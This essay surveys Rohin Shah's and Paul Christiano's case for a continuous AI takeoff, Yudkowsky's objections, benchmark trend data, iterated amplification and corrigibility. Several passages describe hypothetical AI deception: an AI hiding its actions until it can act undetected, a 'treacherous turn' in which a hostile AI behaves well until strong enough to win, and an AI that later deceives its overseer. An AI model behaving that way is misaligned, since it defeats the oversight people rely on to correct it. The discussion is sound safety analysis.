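# Rohin Shah on continuous AI takeoff and his agreement with Paul Christiano

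## What is continuous takeoff, and what did Christiano argue?

In AI safety, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how that period would begin. Some expect capabilities to rise along a curve that people can follow, even if it becomes very steep, while others expect a jump.

Rohin Shah expects AI takeoff to be continuous. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. He now heads AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.) Shah credits two posts from February 2018 with persuading him: Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* and AI Impacts' *Likelihood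 of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Christiano is an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. AI Impacts is a research project that looks to the history of technology for evidence about AI.

### Continuous does not mean slow

In 2020, Shah illustrated the disagreement with numbers. If AI improves by one unit this year, a continuous takeoff might bring gains of two, then three, then five units in the following years. A discontinuous takeoff might bring a gain of two units and then one of twenty or a hundred. Progress can become extremely fast in either case, but in a discontinuous takeoff it far exceeds what people would have predicted by extending the earlier trend.

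Older terms don't clearly separate how long a takeoff lasts from whether it is continuous. According to AI Impacts' summary, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by duration: slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. Bostrom would call a takeoff of a few years moderate, while Christiano might well call it slow.

Despite its name, Christiano's "slow" takeoff would change the world sooner than a fast one. He and his opponents agree that progress would be extremely rapid once AI is well past human level, but they disagree about how much happens before then. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems have already changed the world by the time human-level AI arrives. Scott Alexander illustrates this in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* with a graph in which the slow-takeoff curve is higher than the fast one at every point.

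Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of a sudden jump, called this framing disingenuous when he and Christiano debated *Takeoff speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He argued that the curves line up that way only if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives on the same date in both scenarios, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect it later. He is right about the dates, so "sooner" has to mean sooner relative to superintelligence, which is also the sense that matters for how much warning people get.

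### Christiano's measure

Shah's units of capability are hypothetical, and there is no agreed scale for measuring actual AI capability. Christiano used world output, which economists already estimate. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

Output that doubles in T years grows at a yearly rate g, where (1 + g)^T = 2. At about 3% a year, close to recent experience, doubling takes about 23 years. An eight-year doubling needs growth of about 9% a year, a four-year doubling about 19%, a two-year doubling about 41%, and a one-year doubling 100%. Christiano is therefore predicting several years of growth at six or more times the normal rate before much faster growth starts. He thinks AI that is "merely very powerful" might bring growth of 50% a year,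 and that going from there to 100% would probably take years.

Christiano uses the word "complete" to mean that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts. If output grew by 3% a year for three years and then doubled in the fourth, it would more than double over the four years, but this would not count because the four years include the one-year doubling.

Output is an imperfect proxy for capability, though. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output rises by 12% in the first year, 83% in the second, and more than fivefold in the third. The AI part stays on its trend throughout, yet total output grows by only about a quarter in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. A takeoff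 can therefore be continuous in Shah's sense and still fail Christiano's test.

### The argument of "Takeoff speeds"

Christiano starts from two premises. The first is that a somewhat worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so when many people want the thing, the worse version usually comes first. The second is that a somewhat worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would affect economic growth and military power almost as much as the AI itself. If both are true, incredibly intelligent AI will emerge in a world that slightly weaker AI has already transformed.

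Christiano links the premises with an argument about investment. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the economy. The investor would have collected six months of enormous profits, so somebody would have done it. The argument assumes that investors will see AGI coming and pay for it, which Christiano expects. He also thinks the historical record supports him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

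Christiano applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress feeds further progress. Before any AI is great at improving AI, some AI will be mediocre at it, and before that some AI will help a little. In the 2021 debate he put rough numbers on the process. At some point AI makes the whole field of AI research, humans included, move twice as fast. Perhaps six months later it doubles the speed again, and three months after that, once more. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, the series 12 + 6 + 3 + … would add up to 24 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit inside two years. Physical limits would intervene long before that, but a continuous takeoff can still include an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress in calendar time caused by recursive self-improvement. Christiano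 claims only that AI will overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are, and he sees no reason for this to wait until AI can double its abilities in ten seconds.

Christiano considers human evolution the best argument against his view. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, yet only humans developed technology such as nuclear reactors. If AI development follows the same pattern, the "somewhat worse version" will be like a chimpanzee and of little use, and the next version will run the world. Christiano replies that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for doing science or designing tools. Optimisation tends to produce smooth progress on the measure being optimised, though other measures can change abruptly. AI developers will optimise for usefulness, so he expects it to rise smoothly.

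In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to hire a sales department. Sales leap when the department opens, but only because nobody had tried to sell the products before. This seems a good reason not to rely heavily on the chimpanzee example, but a weaker reason to expect smooth progress, since it doesn't show how usefulness responds when people do optimise for it. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo criticises Christiano's reply but reports that he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

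Another idea is that there is a critical threshold of generality, above which a system can keep learning without limit and below which it stalls. Christiano replies that if such a threshold exists and crossing it is hugely valuable, designers will accept lower speed and higher costs to cross it as early as they can. The first system to cross would therefore be slow and weak, and the crossing would be rather undramatic.

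### How rare are jumps?

Christiano's post is mostly argument, but AI Impacts has counted past jumps in technological progress. It measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. Computer chess, for example, made a jump worth a little over five years in 2007. Jumps worth more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about. AI Impacts had verified around five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and knew of several other likely cases.

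The count excludes measures that start from zero, because the first scooter of any brand would be an infinite increase in the number of those scooters. It also doesn't include the total number of trends examined, so it supports the description "rare" but doesn't give a frequency. AI Impacts had not finished the search and called the matter an open question.

Starting from a low base rate, they asked whether AGI is special. They argued that feedback loops alone do not make it special, because such loops are common and very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. They also considered whether smooth technical progress could cross a threshold where the payoff jumps. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then put in more effort until the faster gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to make, so value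 for money would hardly jump, even if bullet speed did. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern to some extent, since they were a leap in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

This clever argument assumes that people know where the threshold is, since they won't bid up the cost of crossing one they haven't noticed.

### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Fourteen months after the two posts, Gloor (2019) reported in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* finding no convincing reply to them, and no reply longer than a comment from an established researcher. Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* section by section in September 2021.

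He accepts that a worse version comes first but rejects the second premise, that it has nearly the same effect. An AI with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of the impact, or even 10%. Technology has to turn into cognitive ability, and ability into effects on the world, and either conversion can be abrupt. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An almost-critical nuclear pile did exist before the first critical one, but only about an hour before. So one can always find a precursor by looking hard enough, but it may be no use as a warning.

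AI's effects on the world can lag behind its ability, so they may jump suddenly even if ability grows smoothly. Yudkowsky expects regulators to keep capable AI out of housing, medicine and transport, so that economic output stays on its old trend until an AI is strong enough to ignore them. An AI might also hold back deliberately. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, it has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

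He discusses self-improvement using the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces k times as many in the next. A 0.2% change in k can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a k of 0.999 has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with a k of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold.

Alexander doubted the comparison, since neutrons are lost and insights are not. But diminishing returns can have the same effect as lost neutrons, and a toy model of the self-improvement loop shows where Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree. Suppose each improvement to an AI makes possible a further improvement k times as large. While k is below one, the gains add up to 1/(1 − k) times the first improvement, which is 2 times at k = 0.5, 10 times at 0.9 and 100 times at 0.99. If k rises gradually over several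 years, people will see larger and larger gains before it reaches one, which is Christiano's picture. If k goes from 0.5 to above one in a month, or between one system and its successor, they will see almost none of those larger gains beforehand. Christiano's claim about what comes "before there is AI that is great at self-improvement" is true in both cases. Yudkowsky complains that "before" is quietly taken to mean five years when it could mean five days, and he is surely right that continuity alone does not settle how long the interval will be.

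Yudkowsky also stands by his chimpanzee argument. He accepts that AI development may follow a different path because developers aim at usefulness and natural selection did not. But a modest number of genetic changes to an ape produced an animal that could do nuclear physics, so he concludes that some small design changes enormously increase generality, and that an AI project might find one. Its builders could then make the system a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many processors, which no ape could do with its brain. Christiano's reply concerns how soon developers would find such a change, but does not address Yudkowsky's point that such changes exist.

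Yudkowsky reads Christiano's view as leaving no room for secrets, meaning that nobody could spend $1 billion on the path that leads to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. But history has many such secrets. The Wright brothers accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that overtook the best human Go players, came from a small team with a great deal of computing power and few serious rivals. Steven Byrnes later makes a similar argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects superintelligence to come from a new, brain-like paradigm and not from language models, in which case smooth progress in language models would offer little reassurance.

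Christiano argued that leaps like AlphaGo happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the pace, and that even then the leap amounts to only a few years of progress. He expected trillions of dollars to be invested in AI by the time it mattered, with the easy improvements already made long before. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Alexander reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

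Yudkowsky and Christiano spent the rest of their conversation looking for something to bet on. Christiano offered Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, which he thought might quickly reach some starting income below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two. This exasperated Christiano, because Yudkowsky kept saying that events had caught gradualists by surprise. But Yudkowsky's answer follows from his position, which allows ordinary growth in almost everything until shortly before the end. Some months later they settled on one question where their forecasts differed, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

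## Why does Shah expect no sudden jump, and does the evidence bear this out?

Shah's confidence in a gradual takeoff depends on when AGI arrives. In 2020 he put the chance at 95% if AGI comes within a couple of decades, about 80% if it takes three to five decades, and 65–70% if it is centuries away. He based these figures on his own model and did not adjust them for other people's views, or for his prediction that spending five hours with someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would raise his estimate for a fast takeoff.

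Shah's odds of gradual takeoff fall the later AGI arrives because he thinks a jump would need a fundamentally new approach to building AI, and a longer wait leaves more time for one to appear. Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at the institute, expected a higher figure than 65% for the distant case, although his own overall figure for gradual takeoff was only about 70%. Shah conceded that 80% might be right even for AGI centuries away. He suspected that his number had dropped because people at the institute kept calling a jump obvious, so other people's views may have influenced his estimate after all.

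### Why a jump would surprise him

Shah starts from Christiano's argument that a worse version of something usually comes first. When many people work hard to get something, they soon take the easy gains, so we shouldn't expect a big one to remain. Much of the progress in AI has come from applying more and more computing power to fairly ordinary ideas. Shlegeris noted that researchers proposed the main designs for image recognition about twenty years before those designs worked well.

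A jump would therefore require some new approach to overtake deep learning (the training of large neural networks) without warning and reach human level almost at once. Shah thought it would be quite surprising if everyone had missed such an approach for sixty years. He admitted that this argument is weakened by the fact that the extra effort of recent years has gone into deep learning rather than into looking for alternatives.

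Shlegeris tried to argue the opposite. He suggested that a field's progress may depend on how many gifted people have wanted to join it since they were sixteen, and that in AI this number might have grown tenfold in a decade. He also pointed out that physicists sometimes made no progress on a problem for fifty years before they understood it. Shah replied that physicists were often waiting for better measurements. That is only a partial answer because, as Shlegeris then argued, they could have come up with relativity fifty years earlier than they did.

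Recursive self-improvement doesn't change Shah's mind, since he accepts Christiano's argument about it. He adds that humans already improve themselves, for instance with productivity techniques. An AI that could edit its own workings might have an advantage over humans, so steep progress could start earlier, perhaps when AI is otherwise only about as capable as a rat, but progress would still be continuous.

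Shah also expects planning to develop without a sudden jump. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, from November 2021, he and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI systems that rely on long lists of shallow heuristics, or rules of thumb, could produce plans that change the world. Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that such plans require a system to forecast consequences and look for ways around obstacles, and that people will eventually build systems that do this. But he expected the heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to planning, whereas he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change in kind. This part of Shah's view is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of how shallow a heuristic is.

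### Smooth progress can still be fast

Shah gave a fuller account in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026. He told Wiblin that a huge, unexpected leap in capability from one model to the next was "pretty unlikely". He makes no such claim about a model's behaviour. He expects progress to be smooth relative to inputs, chiefly computing power and labour, so anyone who knows how much of each the developers will use should have a decent sense of how much better their AI will get.

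Suppose capability rises by one unit every time research effort doubles. If effort doubles every two years, capability rises by half a unit a year. If AI workers then make effort double every month, capability rises by twelve units a year, even though the relation between effort and capability hasn't changed. Someone tracking the effort would expect this acceleration, but to outsiders who don't know how many AI workers a company is running, it could look a lot like a jump. So the claim that capability rises steadily with effort is weaker than Shah's 2020 illustration, which counted units per year.

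Shah thinks people often expect this too early because they confuse better tools with more researchers. He relies on a model of economic growth that he traces to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. In this model, technology grows faster when there is more technology to work with and more people to have ideas, but new ideas get harder to find. For most of history, richer societies raised more children, who had more ideas, and growth sped up. Since roughly the nineteenth century, people have used the gains to live better, and growth has stayed near 3% a year.

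When output grows at a steady 3% a year, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to output, starting from the same 3%, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8 and the one after that about 4. AI could bring back this accelerating growth, because developers can use the proceeds of progress to run more copies of an AI researcher.

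Shah doesn't think a superhuman coder, an AI that implements any experiment quickly and well, would be enough to cause a sudden jump. Its ideas would be about coding, which he considers less than half of AI research, so he compares it to the microscope. Chip designers once drew circuits by hand, and software now does most of that work. Shah guesses that they are probably ten times as productive as they were two decades ago, yet chip progress followed the same trend, and sustaining that trend required exponentially more people.

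The chip example shows that a trend line can stay straight when tools improve over decades. It is weaker evidence about what happens if a field gets a tenfold improvement in two years, and Shah agrees that the boundary between tool and researcher is fuzzy.

Shah does expect an intelligence explosion eventually. He sees a decent chance that it starts when AI can automate most AI research and then takes five to ten years. One reason is that he expects early powerful AIs to be expensive, a view he has written that he held long before companies released models that reason at length. The first automated researcher might be less capable than a human in many ways, make up for it by exploring enormous numbers of dead ends, and cost more than a human's salary. Progress would accelerate only as the price fell, so he expects the acceleration to take years, not months, after AI first matches human researchers.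 Reaching that point might itself take a decade.

The length of this delay depends on how expensive the first systems are. If an automated researcher initially cost ten times as much as a person, and its cost fell tenfold each year, it would cost the same as a person after one year and a tenth as much after two. Shah expects costs to fall quickly, so his argument supports "years" only if the first systems are very expensive or remain inferior for some time.

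### Measuring the trend

Shah would rather measure progress than argue about where to draw the line between tools and researchers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, sets out a way to measure it. The paper is a collaboration between Google DeepMind, which funded it, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and most benchmarks are informative only briefly, since early models fail nearly everything and later ones pass nearly everything. Ho and colleagues joined 38 of them together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

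score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers then looked for the values that best fit all the scores together, without using release dates.

They found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the result looks mostly linear, and he agreed with Wiblin that this suggests better tools but not yet a growing population of researchers.

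Whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues also related capability to time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. By their formula, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by more than seven, so progress that is linear in capability units is exponential in time horizon.

The line also gets steeper. When the researchers fitted two straight segments, growth rose from 0.352 units a year before April 2024 to 0.689 after it, a 1.95-fold acceleration. This fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration. I would not put much weight on the difference between 1.95 and 2, and the method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none.

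Other data point the same way, though. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the index's growth at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, while describing the figures from before 2023 as very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that growth in time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR measures separately, sped up by 40% in October 2024. The likely cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which developers train heavily by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI found that the index has followed a new linear trend since the first of these models appeared in September 2024.

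The trend grew steeper but does not seem to have jumped, judging roughly by AI Impacts' method of measuring jumps in years of progress at the old rate. In the eighteen months after April 2024, capability rose about 0.5 units more than it would have at the old rate. That extra gain, spread over the whole period, was worth less than eighteen months of earlier progress, whereas the jumps that AI Impacts found to be rare were each worth more than about ten years. Growth was fast but continuous, though it does weaken Shah's remark that progress looks linear. Anyone who reads a straight line as a sign that AI systems are mere tools has reason to ask what a doubled slope means. Here a new training method seems a better explanation than AI systems doing research.

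The measure reduces ability to a single number, and its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Shah accepts such criticisms but thinks the distortions mostly even out over a long trend. A more serious worry is that the measure would miss a jump in the best models' ability once they score close to 100% on every benchmark. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits the method with great empirical success but warns that models are rapidly nearing that limit on many benchmarks.

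### When results jump but ability may not

In early 2020, Shah argued that one popular measure of AI progress, the number of tasks on which AI beats humans, would rise in jumps even if ability rose smoothly. He thinks humans can learn so many tasks because of a few underlying abilities, such as learning from culture, and that almost every task requires these abilities at close to human level. When AI reaches that level, it will start beating humans at many tasks at about the same time.

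The argument is plausible, but a defender of continuity can use it to blame any jump on the metric. It helps to check each case for independent evidence of smooth underlying progress.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a large jump in results between models in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated computer network on which testers measure hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

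An intrusion takes many steps, all of which must succeed, so a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the overall success rate. If an intrusion takes thirty steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 4% of attempts, one at 99% succeeds in 74%, and one at 99.9% succeeds in 97%. The result also had a precursor, since another model had beaten the institute's smaller and weakly defended network in April. The pass rate certainly jumped, but pass rates alone can't show whether hacking ability did too. Counts of how far each model got would be better evidence.

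Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, from October 2026, scores eighteen months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts were also too cautious. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but models had reached 94% by September.

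The Rosetta Stone formula shows how steady progress could produce even that last, large miss. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, a model gaining 0.55 units a year goes from 6% to 50% in one year and to 94% in the next. At that rate, going from 32% to 94% takes about fifteen months. FrontierMath's true slope may differ, so this shows only that the miss doesn't require a jump. Todd's results are mainly evidence of poor forecasting during a period of fast growth.

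Christiano's forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad is more awkward for gradualists. He put the chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, though neither solved the sixth and hardest problem.

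A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28, one point short of gold, so the last step to gold was not a sudden jump. But Christiano had said in advance that losing would move him from about a 30% chance of a fast takeoff to about 50%. The forecasts imply a similar shift. The outcome was twice as likely on the fast-takeoff view as on his, which doubles the odds of a fast takeoff from 3:7 to 6:7, or 46%. The result shows fast growth that Christiano failed to foresee, and by his own account it should have made him less confident in his view.

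The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest estimate gave only even odds that such AI would arrive before 2029. They also now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

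The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, which is what we should see near the start of a continuous takeoff. The group's forecast is not evidence of a jump either. If the group is right, Shah is wrong mostly about dates, but also about "years, not months", because AI would go from replacing the best researchers to beating nearly every expert in about a year or less.

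### Could a new paradigm overtake language models?

All this evidence comes from language models and their close relatives. Byrnes's scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* involves a different kind of system, which a small team takes from unimpressive to superintelligent within a very short time. A reader of *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, the 2025 interview transcript posted for discussion, raised a related objection. Shah considers today's models limited in important ways and expects AGI to take a while. If AI must change fundamentally before it becomes dangerous, a smooth trend in today's models may give false comfort.

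In 2020, Shah answered the general objection that a new paradigm could cause a sudden jump. He argued that, as with the old paradigm, people would notice the new one, put effort into it and quickly use up the easy gains, after which progress would become gradual again. The exception would be an idea that went "immediately" to human level or to a dangerous level, which he thought very unlikely.

Reasoning models are a modest test of Shah's answer. They changed the slope of the trend without a large jump in its level, though many people treated them as a breakthrough. Since at least 2019, Shah had expected developers to use reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind these models. But reasoning models build on language models, and the companies that developed them already had enormous budgets and close competitors. Shah's answer is strongest in those conditions and weaker for an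 approach that few people are pursuing, where the easy gains are still available and a team that finds several of them together could advance a long way before others start competing.

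## Where does Shah agree with Christiano, and where does he differ?

Shah took much of his view of takeoff from Christiano, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent opinions. In 2020 he said that Christiano's arguments felt "very compelling" and that perhaps he should be more confident in them. Even so, he sounded more confident than Christiano. He gave a gradual takeoff a 95% chance if AGI came within a couple of decades, compared with roughly 70% for Christiano.

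Some of the difference may come from definitions, since Christiano measures takeoff by world output and Shah by AI's abilities. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports that Shah would worry if AI stayed at twice human ability for a few months and someone then deployed a system 10,000 times as capable as a human.

### How strong is the case for catastrophe?

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, which Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter a few months later, Christiano explained why he was relatively hopeful. He took two arguments for catastrophe seriously. One is that developers can't tell an AI that is trying to do the right thing from one that wants to kill them, because the hostile AI will behave well until it is strong enough to win. Researchers call this a treacherous turn. The other is that nobody has a precise concept of "doing the right thing", so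 developers can't select for AI systems that do it.

Christiano found these arguments plausible but saw many "saving throws", or ways the arguments could fail. There might be no problem, a little effort might fix it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough. If there were three saving throws, each with an independent 50% chance of working, the chance of all three failing would be one in eight.

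The saving throws are probably not independent, though. Christiano pointed out that if researchers proved alignment impossible, people would find it easier to agree not to build dangerous AI. But a treacherous turn could defeat several saving throws at once. Developers who couldn't detect it might believe that a modest fix had worked, and would then see no reason to hold back.

Shah agreed with most of Christiano's reasoning. He thought that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) saw their own arguments as very strong, while Christiano saw them as plausible but far from decisive, and that this extra uncertainty was enough to make Christiano much more optimistic. Uncertainty has that effect only on someone who starts out optimistic, as Christiano does because people will obviously try to build AI that does what they want. Someone who thinks that most ways of building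 a powerful AI end badly could find the same uncertainty alarming.

Both men expected later evidence to help. Bergal (2019) reports in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* that Christiano thought there wasn't yet good evidence for confident pessimism, so people who weren't worried then might still become worried as AI approached human level. He said he might change his mind if a more powerful AI attempted a treacherous turn without causing a catastrophe. Both told AI Impacts that they could learn from how well the relevant institutions handled similar problems.

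### Iterated amplification

Shah and Christiano both favour prosaic alignment, which means making AI safe with ordinary machine-learning research on systems like today's. They also share a fairly modest goal, an AI that tries to help its user. Such an AI might mistakenly buy apples when the user wanted oranges, but it would accept correction, a trait researchers call corrigibility.

Christiano's proposal for training such an AI is iterated amplification, which Shah explained in 2019 in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*. Suppose a town wants to know whether to repair an old bridge or replace it. The method would work like this:

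1. Developers train a fast AI to imitate a person who answers questions. It does this slightly worse than the person.
2. The person takes the bridge question and splits it into parts, such as what each option would cost and how long a repaired bridge would last. Copies of the AI answer the parts, and the person uses their answers to reach a decision. This is amplification: the team is slower than the AI alone but more capable.
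3. Developers train a new AI to give the team's answer directly. This is distillation, which recovers the speed but loses a little ability.
4. The new AI becomes the assistant, and the process repeats. When the person now asks how long the repaired bridge would last, the AI answers roughly as a person with assistants would have done.

Shah illustrated this with numbers. If the person's capability is 5, the first AI might reach 4, the team 8 and the next AI 7. Capability keeps rising as long as amplification adds more than distillation loses.

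In each round, the AI learns to predict the result of a tree of questions that is one layer deeper. If every question splits into five and a person spends ten minutes on each, a tree with one layer of sub-questions takes an hour of work. A tree with ten layers would take about 230 years. Nobody has to do that work, because the AI learns to give the answer without going through the tree.

The method depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, the assumption that people can split hard questions into easy ones. Shah's example of a hard case was a team trying to solve the last problem in a differential geometry textbook. Nobody on the team knows the subject, and each person has ten minutes, far too little time to read the book.

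In 2020 Shah gave some reasons to hope that hard tasks can be split into parts. The parts don't have to be obvious pieces of the task. Someone asked to run a company could begin by asking what a chief executive needs to think about, and a huge tree of questions has room for many like that. As a reason for doubt, he mentioned the mathematician Ramanujan, whose answers seemed to come in flashes of intuition that would be hard to split up. Shlegeris added that the final AI has to be fast, so a huge tree helps only if there is a much shorter route to the same answer. Shlegeris gave the hypothesis a 30–50% chance of working out, while Shah said that a day's thought could leave him anywhere between 20% and 80%.

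Each new AI must also remain corrigible. In 2019 Shah called this an open problem, though he saw reason for optimism because the team is smarter than the AI it is training and so may be able to judge the AI's work without being fooled.

Being smarter than an AI may not be enough to oversee it. In an example of Christiano's, an AI with access to a million books writes a novel by stitching together passages from a few of them. To catch the plagiarism, its overseer might have to read the whole library, unless the overseer knows everything the AI knows, a property Christiano calls universality. Shah became more optimistic about achieving universality as he read Christiano's posts, and in 2020 he thought he might be more excited about it than about research on splitting up questions. But he noted that universality covers only what an AI knows now, so an overseer could miss an AI that starts out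 honest and later discovers a reason to deceive.

Shah also had practical doubts about iterated amplification, which he described in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*. The method assumes a generally intelligent AI. Christiano argues that if such an AI is even slightly corrigible, it will work out that its user wants to stay in control and not be lied to. Shah wasn't sure developers would manage to build AI that general. He also feared the method would need so much computing power that economic pressure would push developers towards cheaper systems.

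Christiano knew of both problems and remained optimistic, so Shah put little weight on his own doubts. Language models have since made the generality problem less pressing, but the cost problem remains. Shah leaned towards extending existing methods for teaching AI what people want in particular tasks, though he called this speculative. He said his optimism came less from any technical proposal than from expecting people to take the problem seriously and cooperate.

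### Does iterated amplification need a continuous takeoff?

Gradual progress suits iterated amplification because the overseer has to keep up with the AI. In Shah's example, a team at level 8 trains an AI at level 7. The team might cope with an AI slightly stronger than itself, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. But if a training run unexpectedly produced an AI at level 50, the team could no longer reliably judge the AI's work.

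Iterated amplification, though, needs small steps only within one developer's training, and a developer could take them even if capabilities had just jumped somewhere else. If each round took only a day, the method could also take AI from human level to far beyond it within weeks.

A continuous takeoff also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the method, because developers can still skip the checks. It may even make skipping them more tempting. Christiano expects many companies to compete closely during a gradual takeoff, and a company that pays for careful oversight at every step could fall behind one that doesn't. Shah's worry about cost is therefore most serious in the kind of takeoff that he and Christiano expect.

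### Is alignment a "clean" problem?

Christiano told AI Impacts that researchers usually solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible. A problem is clean if one can state exactly what would count as a solution. An example is finding the fewest comparisons a computer needs to sort a list. Early failures on such problems are weak evidence of how hard they are, so Christiano wasn't discouraged that nobody had yet solved alignment.

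Shah accepts the ten-year rule but denies that it applies to alignment, because nobody has formally stated the problem without using intuitive ideas such as "optimization" or "trying to do something". He therefore considers alignment messier than Christiano does and thinks it may take longer to solve.

Christiano thought that if the clean versions of the problem turned out to be impossible, the messy version would need more concerted effort but would tend to be a long list of fairly easy tasks. Shah's objection is compatible with this fallback, but it removes the ten-year timetable. That matters even if takeoff is gradual, because a takeoff lasting only a few years could end before researchers finish the list.

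### Two readings of "corrigibility"

In their November 2021 discussion, Shah and Yudkowsky found that they had been using the word "corrigibility" differently. Shah said that he and his colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had come to treat it as two concepts. The first, which he associated with MIRI, is adding a constraint to an AI that already has a goal, so that the AI lets people switch it off. The second, which he associated with Christiano, is building an AI that learns what its user wants and accepts correction as a normal part of doing so.

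Yudkowsky, who had chosen the word, replied that Christiano seemed to use it much as he did. The next day Shah withdrew most of the distinction. He now thought everyone had meant the behaviour he associated with Christiano, and that MIRI had been investigating whether an AI pursuing a fairly simple goal could behave that way.

Shah still saw a possible difference in why people want corrigibility. Yudkowsky wants it so that people can survive mistakes in building an AI, while others may want it so that an AI can gradually learn what is good. Shah admitted that he had often misunderstood Christiano, so this is weak evidence that the two disagree.

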